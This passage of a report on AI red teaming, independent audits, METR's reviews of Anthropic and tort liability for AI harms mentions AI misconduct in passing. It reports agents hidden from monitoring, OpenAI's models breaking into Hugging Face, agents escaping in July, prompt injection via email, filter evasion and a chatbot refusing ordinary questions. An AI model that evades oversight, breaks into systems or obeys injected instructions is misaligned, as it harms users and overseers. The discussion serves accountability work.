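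However, more publicity can discourage openness. Feffer and colleagues cite an earlier warning by Wood and Duggan that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible weaknesses. An engineer who expects to read about the hurried payment tool in a public report has a good reason not to mention it. One solution is to let the internal team speak freely and have an outsider verify what the company did about the team's findings.

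### Who decides what counts as harm

Better reporting doesn't help if the red team looked for the wrong harm. In a 2023 policy brief for Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues argued that red teams need concrete definitions of harm. According to Feffer and colleagues, the brief also called for other evaluations alongside red teaming. They also cite Bockting and colleagues, who argued for interdisciplinary audits by diverse groups.

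At the insurance company, for example, a red team briefed on fraud could establish that criminals can't get money out of the claims agent, but never ask why it rejects so many claims from people who write poor English. Each rejection might look reasonable on its own, so the pattern would appear only when somebody compared hundreds of decisions, or when claimants and their advisers began to share their experiences.

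A red team also usually takes the system's purpose as given. It can report that an agent wrongly rejects some sick people's claims, but a wider group, including the people who make the claims, should decide whether to let an agent make those decisions at all. The insurer could pay patient groups and claims advisers to help write the scenarios before anyone sets the scope, and have an outsider audit a sample of real decisions every few months.

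Simply inviting the public to attack a system gives people much less influence. In the crowdsourced exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, time limits pushed participants towards attacks that were easy to produce, so more complex risks may have gone untested. Participants who get an hour with a chatbot and a list of targets chosen by the company have no say in which risks the company prioritises.

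A narrow exercise can still be useful despite these criticisms. A METR employee found that a single setting could hide AI agents from Anthropic's monitoring, and engineers could fix this without first settling what "harm" means. The exercise had a definite target, a skilled tester and engineers who could change the system. OpenAI likewise strengthened DALL-E's filters after outsiders got past them with innocent-looking requests.

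Good reporting can make even a flawed exercise more useful. Because Ganguli and colleagues described their method and released their data, later researchers could point out that some crowdworkers kept returning to the same easy kind of attack, which they couldn't have learned from a success rate alone. A company can fairly say that five testers spent ten days looking for dangerous doses and that it fixed what they found, but not that the chatbot is safe *because* a red team tested it.

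### What an audit would add

An auditor could check whether the company fixed what the testers found. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes such checks for developers of the most capable models. Auditors would use deep, secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards.

The audit would cover the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its information security and how managers make safety decisions. A test of a released product can miss all of these. For instance, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, which an auditor who looked only at public products would have missed.

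The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They are different from the access levels AL1 to AL3 proposed by Charnock and colleagues, which describe what an evaluator can see and change. The third column lists what each AAL implies for a reader.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What a reader must still take on trust | Recommendation |
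|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of the information the company supplies | Baseline for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Fewer of the company's statements, but still some | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | That the company isn't carrying out a serious, deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |
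| AAL-4 | The full range, with checks that can rule out significant deception | The auditor's own competence and honesty | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues count a system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The companies that build such systems have very different resources, and AAL-1 is a realistic baseline for them because it matches the best current practice. The leading developers should go further, to AAL-2, because isolated tests of a model can't verify every claim about the organisation that runs it. AAL-2 gives auditors more to examine, so they rely less on what the company tells them.

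Nobody yet has the technical methods or the organisations to carry out AAL-3 or AAL-4 audits. The proposal therefore calls for research and early trials at the leading companies. It also recommends that every audit state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, a developer that replaced its monitoring software in March couldn't keep citing an audit from February.

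Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that evaluate AI companies and could benefit from a growing audit market. That is a reason to examine the recommendation carefully, although their experience also makes them better placed than most to say which kinds of audit are feasible.

Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. An audit needs a claim that the auditor can check, and Cotra considers companies' claims about losing control of AI too vague to verify or disprove. An auditor can use records to confirm that a company's filters ran on every conversation in May, for example, but a claim that the risk of catastrophe is low depends on unsettled scientific questions.

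For those questions, Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Competitors could then learn from one another's safety work, researchers outside the industry could join the debate, and everyone could judge how competent the evaluators were. This approach seems right for open questions about dangerous behaviour. Verification remains useful for more routine claims, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised and fixed the problems.

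### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Three reviews that METR published in October and November 2026 tested these ideas. All three dealt with Anthropic, but METR's access and the company's control over the text differed in each.

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment risk, 20 October | The internal version of Anthropic's August risk report and nothing else | Could veto or redact, but redacted nothing | Risk probably low, but the evidence was far from adequate |
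| Risks from automated research, 5 November | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Risk from July's models low, but they may have crossed an early-warning threshold |
| Pace of AI research, 5 November | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff | Could redact, and removed most of the most informative evidence | Models probably improving about twice as fast as before |

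Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the resulting risk of catastrophe was probably low. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because safeguards or alignment training would prevent a disaster. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

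The reviewers called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples left out of the public report, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public report could not have learned this. Even so, this was a light review of a document that Anthropic had written, so by the standards of the audit proposal it still relied heavily on trust in the company.

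METR had much better access for its study of the pace of research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that they also saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received a chance to try those models.

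METR's review was closer to AAL-2 because METR could compare Anthropic's account with internal records and question the company's researchers. But Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and METR examined the speed of research rather than the company's safety practices as a whole.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised it. One piece of evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Its scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

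When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. If the causes simply add up, a pace that doubled with AI's help would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old one without it. This is a rough guess based on an uncertain estimate, but outsiders could barely estimate AI's contribution at all.

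The review also let readers compare Anthropic's public and private statements. The public version of its August report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was not false, but it sounded much more certain than the company was.

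In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. The timing doesn't show that the review caused the announcement, and METR had no power to force one.

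Readers got these conclusions without much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could reveal that the company had redacted evidence and whether this affected important findings, and it included a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It still thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa).

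Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a recipe for faster AI research would be valuable to competitors and could make the AI race more dangerous. But the same redactions would also protect the company from embarrassment, and a reader can't tell how much they served each purpose. Such redactions aren't inevitable in this kind of work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a trial assessment involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

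An earlier review by METR (2026) had found smaller faults in Anthropic's February case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too coarse to show much. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests, and expected Anthropic to update the public report.

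Just preparing for outside scrutiny can help too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while collecting material for METR, the company came across records that its first search for break-ins had missed and that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

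Together, the reviews gave outsiders better information and gave Anthropic reasons to correct its account. Anthropic still decided how to respond, and METR could not impose any consequence if the company did nothing.

### Threats to independence

An evaluator's conclusions can suffer even if nobody asks for a favourable report. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many ties to Anthropic and no authority that the company can't take away. The autumn reviews came later and were tougher than this criticism might have led a reader to expect, but the point about authority still stands.

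Payment is the most familiar problem. An auditor who depends on a client's fees may hesitate to write something that could lose the client. METR took no money from Anthropic for its November study, though Bot Mutiny reports that METR received free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. METR lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the other companies that have given it access and tokens.

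Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all such financial relationships, and call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. One possibility is a common fund that collects fees from every large developer and assigns the auditors. Developers would still pay, but none could reward or punish a particular auditor.

A company can compromise an outside review by controlling its scope and publication as much as by funding it. A company that sets the scope can steer an evaluator away from its weakest department, and one that can veto the report can suppress the findings. The audit proposal would let auditors choose their own measures and widen the scope when they find something unexpected. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

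Redactions also need to be checked. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6 in March, it saw the unredacted version and judged the redactions against four criteria. That is better than leaving readers to guess whether the redactions were justified, though the reviewer needs to be free to say publicly when one wasn't. Brundage and colleagues also propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, so that somebody with power over the managers sees what the public can't.

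Wanting to be invited back gives an evaluator another reason to be lenient. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors after a critical report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its assessments, and that SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working as evaluators. Having several evaluators protects the public if one goes easy on the company, but it could also make a critical evaluator easier to replace.

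Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The threat of losing accreditation would deter lax auditing, but it wouldn't by itself stop a company from dropping a strict auditor. A fixed-term contract would make that harder, especially if the company had to publish its reasons for ending it early, but only a law could stop the company from refusing to renew it.

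Staff move between AI companies and evaluators, and the two groups mix socially. SE Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Under the rules for accountants, an auditor who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

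The proposed remedy is to require a waiting period for people moving between AI developers and evaluators, and to disclose personal ties. In such a small field, a long waiting period would also keep some of the best people out of the work. Publishing evidence reduces the need for strict separation, because readers who can check an evaluator's reasoning don't have to rely as much on trust. METR has criticized Anthropic despite its ties to the company, but readers can't tell from the published reviews whether an evaluator without those ties would have been harsher.

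### What a company should publish

A company can publish a useful account of its own testing without a perfectly independent auditor. The account should at least cover what testers found, what changed as a result and which known problems customers still face. Here is how the pharmacy might do it, with invented results for the outside evaluation.

| Entry | What the pharmacy publishes |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Five internal testers had ten working days. Four outside evaluators then had 20 business days with the release version. They could not examine the supplier's model internally. |
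| Findings | Internal testers first found 24 problems: 3 critical, 6 high, 9 medium and 6 low. The evaluators found 5 more, including 1 high. |
| Fixes | The pharmacy fixed every critical and high problem. The evaluators retested those repairs on the release version. |
| Accepted risks | The chatbot refuses about one ordinary question in 20. The senior pharmacist accepted this until 1 March because customers can phone a pharmacist instead. Nine medium and low problems also remain, each with an owner and a date. |
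| Omissions | The pharmacy removed the wording of successful attacks. The evaluators confirm that this doesn't affect their conclusions. |
| Expiry | The account lapses after six months, or sooner if the model, medicines database or filters change. |

The number of findings means little without the test conditions, since a superficial test also produces few findings. A test report should also name whoever checked the fixes, because "addressed" can mean anything from a new web form to an extra sentence in the chatbot's instructions.

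The risks a company has accepted are what it will most want to leave out of what it publishes, but they are often the most useful to customers. A parent who knows that the chatbot sometimes refuses reasonable questions can keep the pharmacy's phone number handy. Naming the manager who accepted a risk also makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else did. If publishing the name would invite harassment, the company can publish a job title instead, as long as the board knows who holds the job.

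The evaluators' conclusions should appear in their own words, next to any reply from the company, so that readers can see any disagreement about whether a problem is serious. The company can withhold details that would help an attacker until the problem is fixed, but it should set a date for reconsidering each omission so that none becomes permanent.

How much an organization publishes can depend on the risk. For the engineering company's manual search, a page on the internal website is enough, because everyone who might receive a wrong answer works there. A frontier developer should publish much more, including its redaction policy and its financial ties to evaluators, regardless of what disclosure laws require. It should also keep earlier versions online when it corrects them. METR published both its original and its updated review of Anthropic's February report, which lets readers see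 what changed after the company responded.

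## How red-team evidence affects liability

The pharmacy publishes its test results for customers, but if the chatbot harms a child, the family's lawyers will also read them and ask for the records behind them. Those records could show that the pharmacy took reasonable care, or that its managers knew about a danger and released the chatbot anyway.

Courts have only begun to apply existing law to generative AI, and in the United States much of that law varies by state. But the basic questions are old, and a test record can help answer each of them.

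### What a claimant has to prove

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable and whether a reasonable company would have done more to prevent it. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed the second question as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

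where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a web form that demands a unit of weight costs the pharmacy $3,000 and would remove a 1% chance of a $5 million injury. P × L is then $50,000, so leaving out the form is hard to defend. Juries rarely do this sum, but red-team results provide evidence about P, which would otherwise be a guess.

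Product liability covers harm from defective products. Under strict product liability, the claimant doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. A design can be defective if a reasonable safer alternative existed or, in some states, if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger.

Punitive damages are money added to compensation to punish especially bad conduct. Courts can award them when a company consciously disregards a serious risk, so what its managers knew is very important.

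| Legal question | Where the answer may appear in a test record |
|---|---|
| Was the harm foreseeable? | Scenarios, failures found and testers' warnings |
| Were the precautions reasonable? | Testers' expertise and time, repairs and retests |
| Did a safer design exist? | Proposed repairs, what they cost and how well they worked |
| Did the company know and do nothing? | Severity ratings, who received them and who approved the release |

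### One injury, three records

Suppose a parent tells the chatbot that a child weighs 44, meaning pounds. The chatbot treats the number as kilograms and recommends 2.2 times the right dose, and the overdose permanently damages the child's liver.

In the first version, the pharmacy never tested the chatbot. Its managers can truthfully say they didn't know about the fault, but negligence also covers what they should have known. Confusing pounds with kilograms is a familiar medical error, and an expert witness could reproduce the fault in minutes. The family must still show that reasonable testing would have prevented the injury, which is easy for such an obvious fault but could be hard for one that appears once in 10,000 conversations.

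In the second version, the red team found the fault and the pharmacy added the web form. The injury happens later because the parent selects kilograms by mistake. The pharmacy can show that pharmacists tested the chatbot, managers delayed the release and the form passed a retest. That is strong evidence of care, but the family could argue that the form should have questioned a weight of 44 kilograms for a five-year-old. If a tester suggested that check and managers rejected it to save a day's work, the testing record would also help the family.

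In the third version, the red team rated the fault critical and the product manager released the chatbot without the form. The record now proves that the pharmacy foresaw the injury, could have repaired the fault cheaply and chose not to.

| Question | No testing | Found and fixed | Found and ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable? | Yes, because the error is well known | Yes, but the pharmacy acted on it | Yes, in the pharmacy's own words |
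| Reasonable precautions? | Probably not | Probably, unless a further check was cheap | No |
| Safer design? | The family's expert must propose one | The family must improve on the form | The red team had already proposed one |
| Punitive damages? | Possible if the pharmacy deliberately avoided testing | Unlikely | A serious risk |

Careful testing is a weaker defence against strict product liability. Evidence that the form worked could help show that the design was sound, but the pharmacy couldn't win just by showing that it had been careful.

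### Why following a standard isn't enough

Voluntary standards can help a court decide what reasonable care requires. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* cites a South Carolina appeals court that called evidence of industry standards "often highly probative", and a federal court in Florida that admitted advisory guidelines as evidence but did not treat them as conclusive. If the insurance company's claims agent obeys instructions hidden in an email, a claimant could ask why the insurer ignored NIST's advice to test for prompt injection. If the insurer followed that advice, it could cite the same document in its defence.

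A company can be found negligent even when it follows common industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided if they had carried working radios and heard the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners of these two liable. A company that tests an AI agent only against a checklist written for chatbots could also be held liable, even if most of its competitors do the same.

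Following a standard may also fail to protect a company that knows about a remaining danger. Fryc cites three cases in which courts considering punitive damages treated companies' conduct harshly even though they had followed industry standards. One company had resisted safer designs for economic reasons, another had known about a remaining risk but neither warned of it nor fixed it, and the third had knowingly endangered people. The pharmacy would have the same problem if it ran every recommended test and then overruled the results.

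Most states admit standards as evidence in strict liability cases, but some don't, and a jury that hears the evidence can still find the product defective. Fryc therefore seems too optimistic in suggesting that following widely adopted standards could decide most of these cases when they involve AI.

### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most generative AI, should be held liable mainly for negligence. Negligence is currently the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to these developers, because no state's courts have clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

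Product liability developed around goods that companies sell to consumers, so it may not cover harm from a model that is still in internal testing, has been stolen, or was given away. Negligence, which imposes a duty to take reasonable care, can cover all of these cases. It also takes account of benefits to people other than the developer. If a developer had to pay for every misuse of a model that also helps thousands of people defend their computers, it might withhold the model even when releasing it would do more good than harm.

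Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability, objects that courts applying negligence look for a missing precaution and may find none when nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent a dangerous behaviour. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite that danger can itself be careless, much as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that nobody should take. This reply is persuasive when the danger is obvious, but a jury may struggle to decide how much unexplained risk is too much.

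Weil's other objection is that even if a developer tested too little, a claimant must prove that the missing test caused the injury. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax this requirement when a defendant's carelessness made that type of accident more likely. If records show that a developer cancelled a test of conversations about suicide, for example, a claimant could argue that the test was meant to find exactly the harm that occurred.

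Negligence law also usually gives little protection against purely financial or emotional harm, so it might not help a customer whom an AI sales agent defrauds. Ramakrishnan would expand the duty of care to cover conduct that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. For egregious failures, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to commit suicide, a jury could infer carelessness from the behaviour alone. The developer could then cite an extensive record of successful tests in its defence, but that record would not stop the case from reaching the jury.

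Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives better incentives when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. In one example, a company with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion in harm. The table adds the company's expected costs to Ramakrishnan's figures, assuming the company can lose no more than its assets.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Company's expected cost if liable | Company's cost if courts accept the programme as reasonable care | Expected cost to society |
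|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | Not applicable | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $10 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, a company that considered only its own costs would choose the basic programme. If courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, a negligence rule would make that programme cheaper for the company, at $50 million instead of $60 million. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, the company would still save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. In this example, a negligence rule therefore improves on the incentive under strict liability but is still too weak, which supports Ramakrishnan's conclusion that frontier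 AI also needs regulation before harm occurs.

### What statutes offer companies that test

Texas has one of the most explicit legal protections for red teaming, but it is narrower than some summaries suggest. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, or HB 149, took effect on 1 January 2026. Section 552.105(e) says that a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation in one of four ways:

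- through feedback from a developer, deployer or other person
- through testing, including adversarial or red-team testing
- by following guidelines from state agencies
- through an internal review process, if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk framework.

The NIST condition applies only to internal review. A company that finds a violation through red teaming doesn't have to follow NIST's profile, and following the profile is not a defence by itself. The statute doesn't support Fryc, who describes compliance with NIST's framework as a defence in its own right, or Vital and Clark's *Texas Enters the AI Sandbox with TRAIGA*, which lists it as a separate way to qualify.

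The defence protects a company only from actions that the attorney general brings under the Texas law, not from ordinary negligence claims. The Act gives private individuals no right to sue under it. Most of its prohibitions for businesses also require intent, such as the ban on deliberately designing a system to encourage self-harm. The pharmacy's accidental dosing fault would probably not violate the Act, and the defence would not protect the pharmacy when the injured child's family sued.

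As written, the red-team defence doesn't require a company to fix what it finds, but ignoring a known violation could help the attorney general prove intent. Another section gives companies 60 days after a notice from the attorney general to cure a violation, document the cure and change their policies. Penalties for a violation that the company can't cure range from $80,000 to $200,000. The attorney general can also demand information about a system's known limitations and the measures a company uses to evaluate it, so a red-team report could become evidence in an investigation.

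Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, was stricter. To use its defence, a company had to discover *and cure* a violation and also comply with a recognised risk framework. Colorado replaced that law in 2026. Fryc notes that the state's working group had removed all mention of outside standards from its proposed revision, so companies should check the current text before relying on summaries of the 2024 defence.

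Under California's AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or what caused it, and test records could help either side on both points.

Bills in Illinois (SB 3502 and SB 3590), Maryland (HB 712) and Vermont (H 792) proposed much broader protection. Fryc explains that the bills would shield developers from some product liability suits if they tested and audited their systems in line with industry best practice and gave the state attorney general a data sheet. The sheet would include red-team results and steps taken to reduce risks. Deployers would mainly need a suitable risk management framework.

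Fryc treated all four bills as pending. Unpassed bills in Maryland and Vermont expire when the 2026 session ends, while Illinois bills can remain pending until January 2027, so a company should confirm a bill's final status before planning around it. Rewarding disclosure is sound, but "best practice" is a vague test for immunity. A developer could report a weak red-team exercise and gain protection from liability, leaving its customers to bear the losses.

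The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, takes nearly the opposite approach. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property or data. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can take on the maker's liability.

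Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective, although the company can try to rebut this. Courts can also presume a defect when a case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove. The company may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can restrict that defence. The company could support it with a thorough test that found nothing, but not with its own failure to look for the defect.

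| Law or proposal | Benefit of testing | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149 | Defence for violations found through red teaming | Only against the attorney general's actions under that law |
| Colorado's 2024 Act, now replaced | Defence for violations found and cured | Also required a recognised risk framework |
| California AB 316 | None, but tests can be evidence | Bars the argument that the AI acted autonomously |
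| Illinois, Maryland and Vermont bills | Protection from some product liability suits | Developers would have to report red-team results to the state |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Evidence that a product was safe or a defect undiscoverable | No general defence for careful testing |

### What the court cases have decided

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the makers of the Character.AI chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal court let claims of defective design and failure to warn go forward. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the court treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not about the ideas or expression in its conversations.

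Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling resolved. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the product question remained open. Both views make sense if the ruling is read as deciding only whether the claims could go forward. In January 2026, the parties agreed to settle the case, along with four related ones, before the court reached the merits, so the court never decided whether the company had tested its chatbot properly.

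Testing is more prominent in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed in August 2025 after his suicide. According to Ramakrishnan, the complaint alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google product by one day and compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. It also alleges that chief executive Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming. Proving these allegations could help the family establish negligence and win punitive damages.

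OpenAI denies causing the death. It says it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model passed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's statement that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. A jury might have to decide whether the tests reflected conversations like his, since a model that handles single questions well can still fail in a long exchange.

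The case is now part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. The proceeding began with 12 lawsuits in February 2026 and had grown to 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability but not from negligence claims.

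A related suit in the proceeding shows how approval records could bring other companies into the litigation. First County Bank alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release through a joint safety board while knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. This is also only an allegation, but lawyers will probably ask anyone who signs off on a release what they knew.

Federal courts are hearing related claims. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a judge refused in April to dismiss or pause a case about a man who killed his mother and himself. The ruling addressed the overlap between state and federal proceedings and did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

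Public claims about safety can also lead to lawsuits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed in October. The states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims and rushing out models with too little testing, and Iowa adds a separate count over how the company tests autonomous agents. In November, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other organisations sued five AI developers. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the July escape of OpenAI's agents. These are also allegations, but they show that developers can be sued over careless testing as well as careless releases.

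### Does testing create damaging evidence?

A company could reasonably fear that red teaming will give claimants the proof they need. Ramakrishnan warns that a company's records of its product's risks can help prove both what caused an injury and what the company knew, which gives developers a reason not to investigate. Makers of toxic substances have faced the same incentive, but regulators often require them to test and disclose. Most AI developers in the United States face much weaker requirements.

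An example shows when fear that test records will help claimants might change a company's decision to test. Suppose that without a test there is a 10% chance of an injury, a 50% chance that the claimant then wins, and a $5 million award. A pessimistic assumption is that any test record raises the claimant's chance of winning to 80% and doubles the award, even if the company tried to fix the problem.

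| What the company does | Chance of injury | Claimant's chance of winning | Award | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | 10% | 50% | $5 million | $250,000 |
| Tests and mostly fixes the flaw | 2% | 80% | $10 million | $160,000 |
| Tests and partly fixes the flaw | 6% | 80% | $10 million | $480,000 |
| Tests and ignores the flaw | 10% | 80% | $10 million | $800,000 |

Even on these assumptions, testing reduces the company's expected liability if repairs bring the chance of injury below about 3%. Testing increases it when the company finds a flaw it can't fix well but releases the system anyway. The company could instead delay the release or remove the dangerous feature. The calculation also leaves out the benefit to people whom a repair would spare from injury.

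The figures probably understate the liability risk for a company that doesn't test. Skipping the test for a medicines chatbot could itself be negligent, which would raise the claimant's chance of winning well above 50%. The *Raine* complaint cites a shortened test as evidence of carelessness. Companies have a stronger incentive not to test for obscure dangers, because a claimant may not know that anything needed testing or be able to trace the harm to one model.

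Ramakrishnan suggests several ways for legislatures to weaken that incentive. A developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it failed to look for and disclose the harm, or did not hire competent independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable for failing to hire such investigators. These penalties would help, but they would come after the injury and would matter less to a company already close to bankruptcy. Rules that require testing in advance, such as the EU code's, avoid both problems for the companies they cover.

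### What legal privilege can protect

American law generally lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers made to get legal advice. A related rule protects material that lawyers and their consultants prepare for expected litigation. Neither rule makes the underlying facts secret, a point the Supreme Court made about attorney-client privilege in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). If the pharmacy's chatbot confused pounds with kilograms in March, employees may have to say so under oath even if they reported it to a lawyer.

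Sending every red-team report through the legal department is unlikely to do much to protect them from disclosure in lawsuits, as data breach cases show. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a breach, even though a law firm had commissioned it. The bank already had a contract with the security firm for similar work and had shared the report with dozens of employees, several regulators and its accountant. The court concluded that the bank would have needed much the same report even without a lawsuit.

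The retailer Target had more success in 2015 after it set up two investigations of a breach. One served ordinary business purposes, and the other, run by a separate team, helped lawyers prepare for litigation. The court protected most of the second team's work from disclosure. The pharmacy could take a similar approach by treating its red-team findings as ordinary business records and asking lawyers for separate advice on what the findings mean legally.

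Privilege also has drawbacks. A company can't easily tell a jury that it tested thoroughly while withholding the results the other side would need to check that claim. Publishing a privileged report, or sharing it with an outside evaluator, may give up some of the protection. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records, so deleting an embarrassing report could hurt the company more than the report itself.

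Federal Rule of Evidence 407 gives repairs some legal protection. It generally stops claimants from using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect, but allows the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a disputed precaution was feasible. The rule doesn't cover repairs made before the injury, but those usually help the defendant. California's equivalent does not apply to strict product liability claims.

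Testers can make their reports fairer to the company without hiding anything by describing what happened, how often and under what conditions, and leaving legal conclusions such as "negligent" to lawyers. Managers should record why they accepted or rejected each proposed repair. A finding marked "critical" with no recorded response for six months will look worse in court than one with an explanation, even if the managers had a good reason for their decision.

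### The risks that outside testers face

Hired testers rely on their contract for permission to attack a system. The pharmacy's promise not to sue protects its evaluators only when they test what the pharmacy controls, so the pharmacy should also get written consent from its model supplier. A contract can't authorise attacks on other people's computers or make it legal to produce prohibited material such as sexual images of children.

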